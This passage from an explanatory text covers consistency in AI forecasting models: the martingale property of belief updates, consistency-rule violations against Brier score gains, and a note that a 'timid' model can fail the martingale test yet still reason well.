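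*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) uses the martingale property for a more modest purpose, to guarantee that a model's beliefs settle down as it generates more answers, though they can settle on something false. A different kind of consistency can also improve greatly with little gain in accuracy. In one experiment from *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), violations of consistency rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, fell by 79% to 87%, while the Brier score improved by only 2.7%, from 0.152 to 0.148.

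Akke and colleagues point out that an agent can violate the martingale property, and so fail the test, yet still be good at its task. The timid model does this when it reasons from 60% to a well-founded 80%.
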